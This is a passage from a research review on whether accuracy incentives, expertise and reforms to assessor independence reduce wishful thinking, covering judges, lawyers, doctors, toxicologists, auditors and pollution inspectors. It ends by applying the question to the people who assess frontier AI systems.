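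Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns on crime in cities. Numerical skill then helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it was welcome than when it was unwelcome, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues suggested that skilled people accept the obvious reading when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. That would be another case of stopping early when the news is good, though here only skilled people benefit from continuing.

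The finding has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, although Kahan and Peters disputed their test and reported a successful replication of their own. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Persson and colleagues did not find clear evidence that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

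Even a successful replication would be hard to interpret, because Democrats and Republicans already hold different beliefs about what gun laws do. Someone with good reason to think that bans reduce crime should carefully check a table that seems to show the opposite, whatever they want to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) measured and controlled for these prior beliefs. Party loyalty still affected how people judged evidence, but its effect was no larger among more sophisticated reasoners. The effect of prior beliefs was larger among them.

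All of this research compares people who differ in skill, so it does not test what happens when one person thinks harder. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) used time pressure and a memory task to vary how much people thought while judging arguments about climate change. When people thought more, their judgements fitted their earlier beliefs more closely, but political party had no more influence once the researchers had controlled for those beliefs. The closer fit need not be motivated reasoning, because a person with no wish for either answer would also use what they already believed to judge a new argument. Even so, SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a conference abstract about a planned replication, describes the original study as suggesting that elaborate reasoning enhances motivated reasoning.

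Khanna and Sood (2018), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, added a small reward for correct answers to a task like the one with the handgun table. The reward reduced partisan errors, so some people had evidently understood the unwelcome result and chosen not to report it. But it also increased the bias in people's judgements of the data's credibility. Like Drobner's students, who adjusted how important they thought a test was, these people seem to have shifted the bias to a question that carried no reward. An engineer with a bonus for reading a gauge correctly could do the same by deciding that the gauge is unreliable.

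More evidence does not necessarily help either. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services. The politicians' existing attitudes biased their answers, and more evidence made this bias stronger, not weaker as the researchers had expected, possibly because a longer list of figures offers more to choose from. The result does not show that the politicians would have been more biased if they had worked harder on the same evidence, because they had no financial reason to be accurate and several figures are harder to take in than one.

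### When effort makes the evidence clearer

Effort is most likely to help when it leads to an answer that someone can check. Experiments have shown directly that people are less biased when the evidence is clear, both with the patterns that Engelmann and colleagues used and with the explicit hints in Castagnetti and Schmacker's study. It is still partly an inference that people can reach such clarity by working harder and lose their bias as a result, based on the fragile result for participants who sometimes counted dots.

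Having someone other than the assessor select the evidence should also help, though the support for this is mixed. Assigning people explicit feedback prevented them from discounting bad news about their intelligence. But people who saw the whole grid were as biased as those who searched it, and the Danish politicians misread figures that researchers had chosen for them. Choosing the evidence for assessors seems to help only if that evidence is hard to misread.

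The case for fixing the stopping point beforehand is entirely inferred, because none of these experiments compared people who had to commit to an amount of evidence in advance with people who were free to stop. People do stop sooner when the news is good, and the arithmetic of repeated readings shows how much damage this can do if they discard the bad news that came first. But a fixed stopping point would not reduce the extra weight that people give to welcome evidence while they are still looking.

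Researchers could use the factory game to run the missing test. They could let half the participants stop whenever they liked and require the other half to watch 30 items, with a large prize for accuracy on some trials and a small one on others. If the large prize made those who could stop early watch for longer only when the first items were unwelcome, it would increase both their effort and their wishful thinking. Until someone runs such a test, a council that offers its engineer a bonus would be wise to agree beforehand on how many readings to take and where, and to ask for all of them in the report. The same precautions would suit tests of AI systems.

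## Whether expertise protects against wishful thinking

The experiments described so far mostly tested people with no training in what they were judging. An engineer who has inspected dams for twenty years may recognise a crack at once, and may have learned to keep fear and loyalty out of the judgement. If so, people who assess risks for a living are less prone to wishful thinking than the experiments suggest. But training may also teach engineers a great deal about dams without making them any less likely than other people to favour the answer they want.

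The experiments that randomly assign motives have mostly involved lawyers and judges. Research on doctors, toxicologists and bankers is closer to risk assessment, but it either compares people who chose their own jobs or compares forecasts with outcomes. Self-selection or ordinary error could therefore explain much of what it finds.

### Judges who share the public's politics

The best evidence that training protects people comes from *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), in which Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on two invented cases.

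In the first case, a law forbade leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the water was for migrants crossing illegally, and the other half that it was for construction workers building a border fence. In the second case, a police officer had passed confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that this was a crime. Depending on the version, the centre either gave advice on abortion or counselled women against it.

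These details were irrelevant to the legal question, but they affected the public's rulings. Among people with hierarchical and individualistic values, 77% ruled against the defendants helping migrants and 41% against those building the fence. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, 52% ruled against the first group and 74% against the second.

The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values than when it conflicted with them, averaged over the two cases.

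| Group | Bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

The judges were clearly less biased than the public, although they may still have had a small bias. The estimate for students is too imprecise to show whether they were more like the public or the lawyers.

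The judges did have political leanings, and they divided along much the same lines as the public when they rated the seriousness of risks such as climate change and legal marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that training protects people only within their own field. The evidence that it doesn't protect them outside that field is weaker, because no one varied the motive in the risk ratings. People with different values may disagree about climate change because they have read different things.

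This pattern makes general intelligence an unlikely explanation for the judges' impartiality. Judges do better than the public on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, but they still divided over climate change. Kahan and colleagues think that experienced lawyers recognise a type of case much as a chess master recognises a position, so they attend to the features that matter. In this report's terms, training increases signal precision. The public split almost evenly over the police officer, but more than 80% of lawyers found a violation, whatever their values and whichever centre they read about. Because the case was not very ambiguous to the lawyers, their sympathies had little influence on their decisions.

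Lawyers agreed less about the water containers, and their rulings still showed no sign of bias. This could mean they had also learned to disregard their sympathies, but the margin of error for that case alone was 22 points either way.

The judges had no client and nothing to fear from either ruling, so the experiment tested them against a fairly mild motive. They also knew that the study compared professionals' legal reasoning with the public's, which may have made them careful. Agreement among lawyers is good evidence about what the law is, because a legal rule depends partly on how trained lawyers read it, whereas a dam can collapse even if every engineer agrees that it is safe.

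Banuri, Dercon and Gauri reported a less reassuring result in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019). They gave a table like the one in the skin cream experiment to staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, whose jobs included interpreting evidence about policy. The staff read the table less accurately when the numbers were about minimum wages than when the same numbers were about a skin cream, and their mistakes tended to fit their political views. But as with the handgun table, their earlier beliefs could explain these mistakes without wishful thinking. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases the researchers had found.

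### Lawyers who take a side

Lawyers learn that they can argue for a client without coming to believe in the client's case. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) tested this in ten experiments, two of them with practising lawyers.

In the first of these two, 200 lawyers imagined working on a trade secrets lawsuit in which a chemical company was suing a former employee for $8.5 million over a book he had written. The researchers randomly assigned each lawyer to represent either the man or the company. The lawyers then read about good and bad things the man had done, such as saving a boy from drowning or stealing a credit card, and rated how far each act reflected his true self.

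Lawyers on the man's side rated his good acts as truer to him than his bad ones, by 1.0 point on average. Those on the company's side rated his bad acts as truer to him, by 0.5 points. All of them had read the same facts, and none had yet done any work for their imaginary client.

The second experiment, with another 200 lawyers, added an accuracy incentive by entering those who correctly guessed whether the man had stolen trade secrets in a lottery for $200. The lawyers' ratings of his character still depended on which side they were on, but the gap between the two sides was 0.9 points instead of 1.5. The incentive may not have caused the smaller gap. Lawyers in the first experiment had also written about what they would find fulfilling in the job, which probably strengthened their attachment to the client, and those in the second read the text of the relevant law.

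The lottery rewarded correct guesses about the theft, not ratings of character, so the ratings do not show whether paying for a judgement can reduce bias in that judgement. The incentive was also small, worth about $2 for a correct guess if there was one prize and half the lawyers guessed correctly. Across all ten experiments, with 3,104 participants, Melnikoff and Strohminger found that taking a side changed beliefs about guilt and punishment as well as character. They conclude that advocates cannot control the bias.

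It is hard to tell whether training made the lawyers less biased than novices. In one of the other experiments, ordinary online participants prepared to defend or prosecute a man accused of robbing a jewellery store. The two sides' ratings of his character differed by 1.8 points, more than in either group of lawyers, but the lawyers were judging a different man and crime.

These ratings may fall outside the field in which training protects lawyers, because a person's character is not a legal question. Predicting whether a legal argument will succeed falls within that field. In a classroom exercise, Spamann (2020) had law students argue for a randomly assigned side, and within 40 minutes their predictions favoured that side. It did not help to remind them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy. However, the students were still in training, and students in Kahan and colleagues'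 study may have been less impartial than qualified lawyers.

The lawyers who showed no bias in that study were playing the part of a judge, while Melnikoff and Strohminger's lawyers had a client. Professional training may therefore help people set aside their politics but not their role. An engineer who dislikes a dam's owner might still assess the dam fairly, yet become too optimistic about it after joining the owner's team. A fee from the owner would add another motive for optimism.

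### Doctors and dying patients

Doctors who estimate how long a patient will live are judging a feared outcome in their own field. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago. They got estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients and later compared the estimates with the dates of death.

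Half the patients died within 24 days. Only 20% of the estimates were accurate, meaning the patient lived between two thirds and four thirds of the predicted time. Of the rest, 63% of all estimates were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, the predicted survival was 5.3 times the actual survival. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers, not the patients, so they had no need to soften them out of kindness.

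The figure of 5.3 overstates the optimism. Suppose a doctor predicts that two patients will each live 60 days, and one dies after 10 days while the other lives for 360. The doctor was wrong by a factor of six in each direction, but the ratios of predicted to actual survival are 6 and one sixth, which average 3.1.

The larger number of optimistic errors is stronger evidence of wishful thinking, but some of that excess could also arise without any wish. A few patients live much longer than the rest, so most patients die before reaching the average survival time. If every patient faced the same constant daily risk of death and a doctor correctly gave the average survival, 49% of the estimates would count as too optimistic and 26% as too pessimistic. The actual doctors leaned further towards optimism than this. However, a doctor who gave the median survival, which half the patients outlive, would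 make about as many optimistic errors as pessimistic ones. The amount of optimism left to explain therefore depends on what the doctors meant by their estimates.

Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors with less contact with a patient may judge better because they are less personally invested in the outcome. In a commentary published with the study, the physician Julia Smith wrote that doctors become attached to patients they have long known and hate to admit that death is near. Yet according to the published figure, each extra year that a doctor had known a patient raised the odds of an overly pessimistic estimate by 12%. If attachment had produced wishful thinking, longer acquaintance should have led to more optimistic errors.

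The SUPPORT study asked doctors how likely seriously ill patients were to survive for two months and for six. Zhong and Lynn compared the doctors' six-month probabilities with those from a statistical model and found no clear bias in either direction. This resembles the experiments with picture cards, where wishes affected people's predictions but hardly affected the probabilities they gave. The patients in the two medical studies also differed, so the form of the question may not explain the different results. Still, a town council would be wise to ask its engineer how likely the dam is to fail within a year instead of how many years it will last.

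### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists often have to decide whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals also endangers people. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists who worked for industry regarded chemicals as more benign than university and government toxicologists did.

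*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports how the 312 British toxicologists who replied answered similar questions. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| Country and statement | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it does so in humans | 22% | 53% | 49% |
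| Britain: the same statement | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| Britain: an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 52% | 50% | 37% |

The last two rows suggest wishful thinking most strongly. British toxicologists in industry were more likely than those in universities to trust animal tests in general, but less likely to trust a test that had found cancer. A general distrust of animal tests cannot explain that reversal. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic describe the same pattern in a shorter account of the American survey. We would expect this pattern if people trusted a method less when it gave an unwelcome answer.

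However, government toxicologists in Britain, who had no chemicals to sell, also had less faith in a positive cancer result. They may have had a scientific reason, because laboratories often give animals very high doses. 86% of all the British toxicologists agreed that some of the resulting cancers come from effects that occur only at such doses. Someone who believes this can trust animal tests in general and still doubt a positive cancer result. The gap between British industry and university toxicologists on the cancer statement was also only about 10 points, which could be due to chance.

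The toxicologists also chose where to work, and people who think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a company that makes them. Women rated most of the hazards as more serious than men did, and they made up 23% of the British toxicologists in industry but 38% of those in universities. The industry toxicologists also had more experience of testing chemicals. Slovic and colleagues say that separating these influences would take further research. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, reports that among 150 Canadian toxicologists surveyed, technical judgements were associated with gender and general outlook on society as well as with employer.

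The surveys do establish that expertise had not made the evidence clear. The British toxicologists graded how strongly the results of each of four animal studies showed that a chemical caused cancer. Only eight of the 312 gave the same four grades as an official American panel. Neil and colleagues call the differences between employers "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Toxicologists had a great deal of room to favour one side, unlike lawyers whose training had given them a shared sense of the right answer.

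### Bankers' own houses

A professional may knowingly understate a risk to protect an employer. Cheng, Raina and Xiong examined this possibility in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by studying the home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked with securitised mortgages, which are home loans bundled together and sold to investors. If these managers had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their own homes or put off buying.

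On average they did neither between 2004 and 2006. They were no more cautious than comparison groups of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers whose work had nothing to do with housing, and some were particularly aggressive in buying more property. This makes it unlikely that most of them were selling investments they expected to fail.

The managers had far more of their own money at stake than any laboratory prize offers, yet they did not see the danger. This counts against the idea that high stakes are enough to produce accurate beliefs. It is weaker evidence of wishful thinking, because many people with no stake in mortgage securities also failed to foresee the crash. People who were already optimistic about housing may have been drawn to the industry, and large bonuses may have encouraged managers to buy bigger homes. The comparison cannot rule out these explanations, because researchers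 cannot randomly assign people to careers in mortgage finance.

### Fast and clear feedback

Experience improves judgement only if people can find out when they were wrong. Kahan and colleagues draw on the work of Howard Margolis, who held that experts train their perception by reviewing their successes and failures. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein argued that expert intuition deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them.

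Weather forecasters have the opportunity to discover their mistakes. Murphy and Winkler showed in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. If a forecaster says 20% on 300 days when the true chance is 30%, it will rain on about 90 of those days instead of the expected 60, so the mistake will be obvious within a year.

An engineer who looks after 20 dams for 30 years may believe that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. If that is right, there is a 94% chance that none will fail in that time. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 55%. An uneventful career is therefore weak evidence that the engineer was right, but it is easy to mistake for proof. Acting on a warning can also make it impossible to check. If the council drains a reservoir on the engineer's advice, no one will learn whether the dam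 would have failed.

Doctors fall between the two. Their patients' deaths show them how accurate their estimates were, often within weeks, but the doctors in Chicago typically referred only eight patients a year to a hospice. Christakis and Lamont also note that medical training pays little attention to prognosis. After they adjusted for other differences, the quarter of doctors with the most years in practice had 63% lower odds of an overly optimistic estimate and 78% lower odds of an overly pessimistic one. Since both kinds of error fell, these doctors had probably become better at reading the evidence rather than just more pessimistic. A simple comparison by years in practice showed no important difference, so the finding depends on the adjustment.

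Feedback does not always correct a bias when people care about the answer. Weather forecasters seldom have much reason to want a dry day, so their accuracy does not show that they would resist wishful thinking if they did. Football fans remained too optimistic about their teams through a whole season, and the managers who competed in repeated tournaments remembered their past performance as better than it had been. Experts with a stake in the answer may need someone else to keep a written record of their predictions and the outcomes, because they may not remember their mistakes accurately enough to learn from them.

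## Assessors paid by the party they assess

A dam's owner often chooses and pays the engineer who inspects it, much as an AI developer may pay the people who test its systems. The fee gives the engineer a directional motive, because an owner who dislikes the report can hire someone else next time. If the town council offers the same engineer a bonus for accuracy, the bonus and the owner's fee may reward different answers.

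The fee may lead the engineer to deliberately write a report that is too favourable in order to keep the owner's business. Or it may lead the engineer to sincerely believe that such a report is accurate. These problems need different remedies.

### Lying for a client and believing the client

An engineer who deliberately understates a risk is weighing one gain against another, so a council can work out what would stop them. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a crack will widen, and the engineer reports 10%. Under the quadratic rule described earlier, this costs them 4% of the maximum bonus on average. If the lower figure also raises their chance of keeping a £50,000 contract by 10 percentage points, it gains them £5,000 on average. The council would have to offer a maximum bonus of more than £125,000 to outweigh that gain. If the owner had no say in who got the contract, a maximum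 of £100 might be enough. The council could also repeat some of the measurements and strike off engineers whose figures do not match.

None of this deters an engineer who sincerely believes the 10% figure, because they expect a repeat measurement to prove them right. A remedy has to act before the belief forms, for example by hiding who is paying until the engineer has recorded a first judgement, or by providing clearer evidence. Having someone other than the owner award the contract could reduce both lying and wishful thinking, because the engineer would have less reason to want a result that pleases the owner.

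An assessor could earn the same fee by lying, so the money alone doesn't explain self-deception. A plausible explanation is that most people dislike lying, and an engineer who believes the report can take the fee with a clear conscience. Fear gives people a more direct reason to deceive themselves, because only a sincere belief relieves it.

Researchers can test whether assessors who favour their client are lying or believe what they report by paying them for an accurate judgement that does not benefit the client. Assessors who were lying have no reason to distort that judgement, but those who believe their reports will still get it wrong. Researchers can also vary when assessors learn which answer would benefit them. Assessors willing to lie can do so whenever they find out, but talking themselves into a belief should be easier if they find out before looking at the evidence than after forming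 an honest opinion.

### Two sides of one lawsuit

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students work in pairs, playing the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both students read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, and knew that a judge had already ruled on them. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and legal fees rose every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the judge's award would apply.

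Before negotiating, each student predicted the award and earned money or course marks if the prediction was close. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs predicted about $21,800 more than defendants on average. The judge had awarded $30,560. Although exaggerating might have helped a student in the negotiation, an exaggerated prediction could only reduce their chance of the reward. The gap is therefore good evidence that the students believed much of what suited their side.

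In 1995 Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer had used the same case to test whether it mattered when students learned which side they were on. Some learned before reading the file, and others only afterwards. The two sides' predictions were further apart among students who knew their side while they read. This fits sincere bias, since both groups had the same interests by the time they made their predictions. But a student who knows they must argue for the plaintiff has a practical reason to look for the plaintiff's best points, and may remember those points better. This one-sided preparation could bias the student's judgement even if they did not much care who won.

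In the 1997 experiment, the researchers asked another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell to about $4,700, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. With so few pairs, the true gap could plausibly still be as large as about $17,000. The instructions also told students that judges' rulings are often worse than disputants expect, so some may have lowered their expectations without seeing the evidence differently. This explanation is less likely because, in an earlier experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, telling students about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. Those students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

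Everyone in the 1997 experiment could earn a reward for accuracy, so it shows that the bias can survive such a reward. It cannot show whether the reward reduced the bias, because there was no comparison group without the reward. The experiment offers some support for the intermediate view, because one specific task, listing weaknesses, made a large difference. But the reward alone had evidently not led the other students to do that task well enough. An engineer with a bonus might likewise spend longer on a report without writing down why the dam could fail. A council could require the engineer to list those reasons.

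### Learning the commission first

In a 2020 study by Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen, advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who learned which investment carried the commission before judging the two gave more biased advice than those who learned afterward.

If the advisers had simply been willing to lie for money, the order should have made no difference, because the commission was equally tempting either way. The result suggests that many were unwilling to recommend an option they had already judged to be worse, but could persuade themselves it was better if they knew about the commission before judging. In the cost-and-comfort model, an honest first opinion raises the mental cost, λ. The advisers who learned early may also have looked less carefully at the two investments once they knew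 which one they wanted to recommend, which would not require deceiving themselves.

The commission rewarded a recommendation whether or not it was good for the client, so the experiment does not test accuracy incentives and is compatible with all three views about them. Its practical lesson concerns when assessors learn whose interest is at stake. An engineer who knows from the first telephone call that the owner is paying cannot judge the dam before learning this. If a third party arranged the inspection, the engineer could examine photographs and readings and record a first judgement without knowing whether the owner, an insurer or the people living below the dam had asked for it.

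### Auditors and agents

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) first studied 139 auditors who worked for one of the large American accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports shop had sold 12,000 lifetime memberships at $70 each, along with shorter ones, and counted all the money as income for that year. The auditors had to say whether they accepted the company's accounts.

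Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company accepted its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The rules were the same in both versions, so the identity of the client should not have mattered. The auditors' experience made no difference to the results. There was no neutral group, so part of the gap may have come from auditors being unusually strict when working for the investor.

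These auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently joined the firm from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. But they received no reward for accuracy and had no real client to please, so the experiment cannot show whether they gave their own beliefs or what they thought an auditor in that position would say.

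Two further experiments tested belief more directly, with members of the public instead of auditors. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four. One person was buying a company, another was selling it, and each had an agent to advise them. The agents wrote a report on the company's value that both the buyer and the seller saw. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. They earned $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million figure given by a panel of eight professors.

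| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Buyers' agents, private valuation | Sellers' agents, private valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | How the client paid the agent | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Second | How well the agent knew the client | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The agents could not help their clients by skewing these private figures. They could also bet on their accuracy and win $6 if they were within $1.5 million. In the second of these experiments, 57% took the bet but only 25% were close enough to win it. The agents were aware of some bias but underestimated it. In the first experiment, their estimates of how far their roles had moved them implied a gap of about $1 million between the two sides, when the real gap was almost $8 million.

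The way agents were paid had no significant effect on their bias. Some received a fixed $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others depended on the client for a bonus afterwards. All three groups favoured their own side. There were only about nine agents for each combination of fee and role, so the experiment can't rule out a considerable effect. But the fixed-fee agents were still biased, even though they gained nothing from a high or low price.

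That result suggests that switching assessors to a flat fee would not protect them from bias if they still work on behalf of a client. It also raises doubt about whether the agents' bias was wishful thinking. Moore and colleagues suggest that arguments for one side come to mind more easily once a person has worked for it. The agents had also seen their client's valuation and might have stayed close to it, though the gap between the sides remained when the researchers took that valuation into account. Some agents may also have matched their private figure to their public one to appear consistent.

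The experiments give the second view some support, since the agents could earn money by being impartial but failed to be. The support is limited because $3 is very little and everyone had the same offer. A stubborn bias would also be expected here under the intermediate view, because a young company's value is uncertain and the agents had only a packet of information to study, so they could not have learned much more through extra effort.

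### Forensic experts who thought they knew their side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to judge how dangerous an offender is. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that if the two experts disagree, it may be because each side looked for someone likely to support it. To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 experts to review case files and deceived some into believing they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

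All the experts scored the same four files using two established risk assessment instruments, according to Big Think. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference that large would mean that a prosecution expert rated the same offender as more dangerous than a defence expert did about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for unbiased experts. The other differences were smaller, and the researchers say they found the effect in some of the experts.

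The side these experts worked for influenced them despite their training, experience and standard method. This agrees with the earlier finding that practising lawyers lean towards a client they have only imagined. It is less clear whether the experts believed their scores, since one who hoped for more work might have shaded them knowingly. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when the researchers later sent participants their results for comparison, many apparently still did not see the problem in themselves. That suggests they were sincere, although someone who had shaded a score on purpose would be unlikely to admit it.

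The experiment did not vary any reward for accuracy, so it is not evidence for any one of the three views over the others. It does show that the usual conflict between experts hired by opposing sides has more than one source. If the court appointed the experts, the two sides could not choose sympathetic ones, and the experts would not feel that they belonged to a side. A bonus for accuracy would solve neither problem, and it would be difficult to award because predictions about offenders who stay in prison can rarely be checked.

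### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The largest test of a reform was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions from the chimney and waste pipe, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. The other factories kept the existing system.

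For the chosen factories, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

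Near the end of the second year, the researchers ordered the same repeat checks at some of the other factories, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both systems. The first two rows of the table cover soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and the last covers all the pollutants.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
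| Auditors' soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with repeat checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance across all pollutants by about 80%.

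Most of the original problem was plainly deliberate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. An auditor who sincerely misread an instrument in the client's favour would produce figures that were somewhat too low across the whole range, but these figures clustered just under the limit. The repeat checks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. Auditors who wrote down a standard passing figure made those factories look dirtier than they were, which no client would want.

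Several firms audited factories under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the share of readings within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at the factories in the reformed system. The firms could evidently produce less flattering reports when they had reason to, so the reform did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

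The reform also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system. A few extremely high readings at the other factories account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in waste water and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

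The way the regulator punished factories probably explains this pattern. It ordered or threatened closure, or had the power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty factory than for one slightly over the limit. Better assessments made people safer because the regulator acted on them.

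### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show which of the changes made auditors more truthful, because every factory in the reformed system got all of them. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money and invent readings as before. If they were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of measuring.

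The accuracy payments began a year after the other changes, so the timing gives some indication of their effect. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor who moved from the bottom group to the top one could earn 50% more per audit, a much larger incentive than most laboratory prizes.

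Auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution than those in the old system from the first season, before any of their pay depended on accuracy. The figures they reported then fell gradually over the year, presumably because factories were cleaning up. When the accuracy payments started, their figures rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, while figures under the old system stayed roughly flat. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the payments improved reporting beyond what the other changes had achieved.

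That conclusion is reasonable but less secure than the main result, because the researchers did not choose at random which auditors would get the accuracy payments. Other things also changed at the same time. The researchers drew a new allocation of auditors for the second year, and the number of firms working in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27. They also showed auditors how the new formula worked by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings. Auditors therefore learned that the repeat checks were being used to grade them, which could have made them more careful even without a bonus. Finally, the jump was in reported pollution, and the researchers could not compare the two groups' accuracy before and after the payments began because there were no repeat checks at the other factories in the first year.

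Checking by itself may have improved accuracy. Some auditors unexpectedly had a factory under the old system checked during the final round. They then reported more accurately at other factories under that system, where no bonus was available. The researchers treat this evidence as tentative.

The Gujarat results offer encouraging support for the view that pay disciplines judgement when it comes to what auditors report, but only weak evidence about what they believe. The results are also consistent with the second view, which holds only that rewards cannot reduce self-deception, because these auditors were mostly lying or not checking. They fit the intermediate view too. An auditor who takes a sample and sends it to a laboratory gets a number that leaves little room for wishful thinking, so paying enough to cover that work, and then rewarding accuracy, should make auditors both more honest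 and better informed.

A later trial could test the parts separately by keeping repeat checks everywhere and randomly varying whether the factory or the regulator chooses the auditor and whether the auditor's pay depends on accuracy. It could also ask auditors for a judgement that a laboratory cannot settle, such as how likely a filter is to fail within a year, and reward accurate answers whoever chose the auditor. If auditors chosen by the factory were still more optimistic than those chosen by the regulator, even with a large reward, the remaining bias would probably be sincere, and the regulator would do better to change who hires the auditor than to raise the bonus.

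## Which judgements about frontier AI effort can make clearer

No published experiment appears to have measured wishful thinking in the people who assess frontier AI systems. The nearest recent study, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), examines how AI agents reason. Any view of how a bonus would affect human assessors is therefore inferred from studies in other fields, such as the experiments with patterns and lawsuits and the trial with pollution auditors.

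How well the inference holds depends on what the assessors have to judge. They can run a test on an AI system thousands of times, which engineers can't do with a dam, but some of their questions would stay open however many times they ran it.

### Who assesses frontier systems and who pays them

Developers do much of the assessing themselves. Their internal teams typically test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then whether the safeguards are good enough, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Outsiders may check that work, use their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when to involve them and how deeply. The Forum says the field still has to develop a sustainable way to fund outside assessment.

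OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in free use of its models, and that some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Its sample contracts require assessors to get written approval before they publish, and treat what they discover by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

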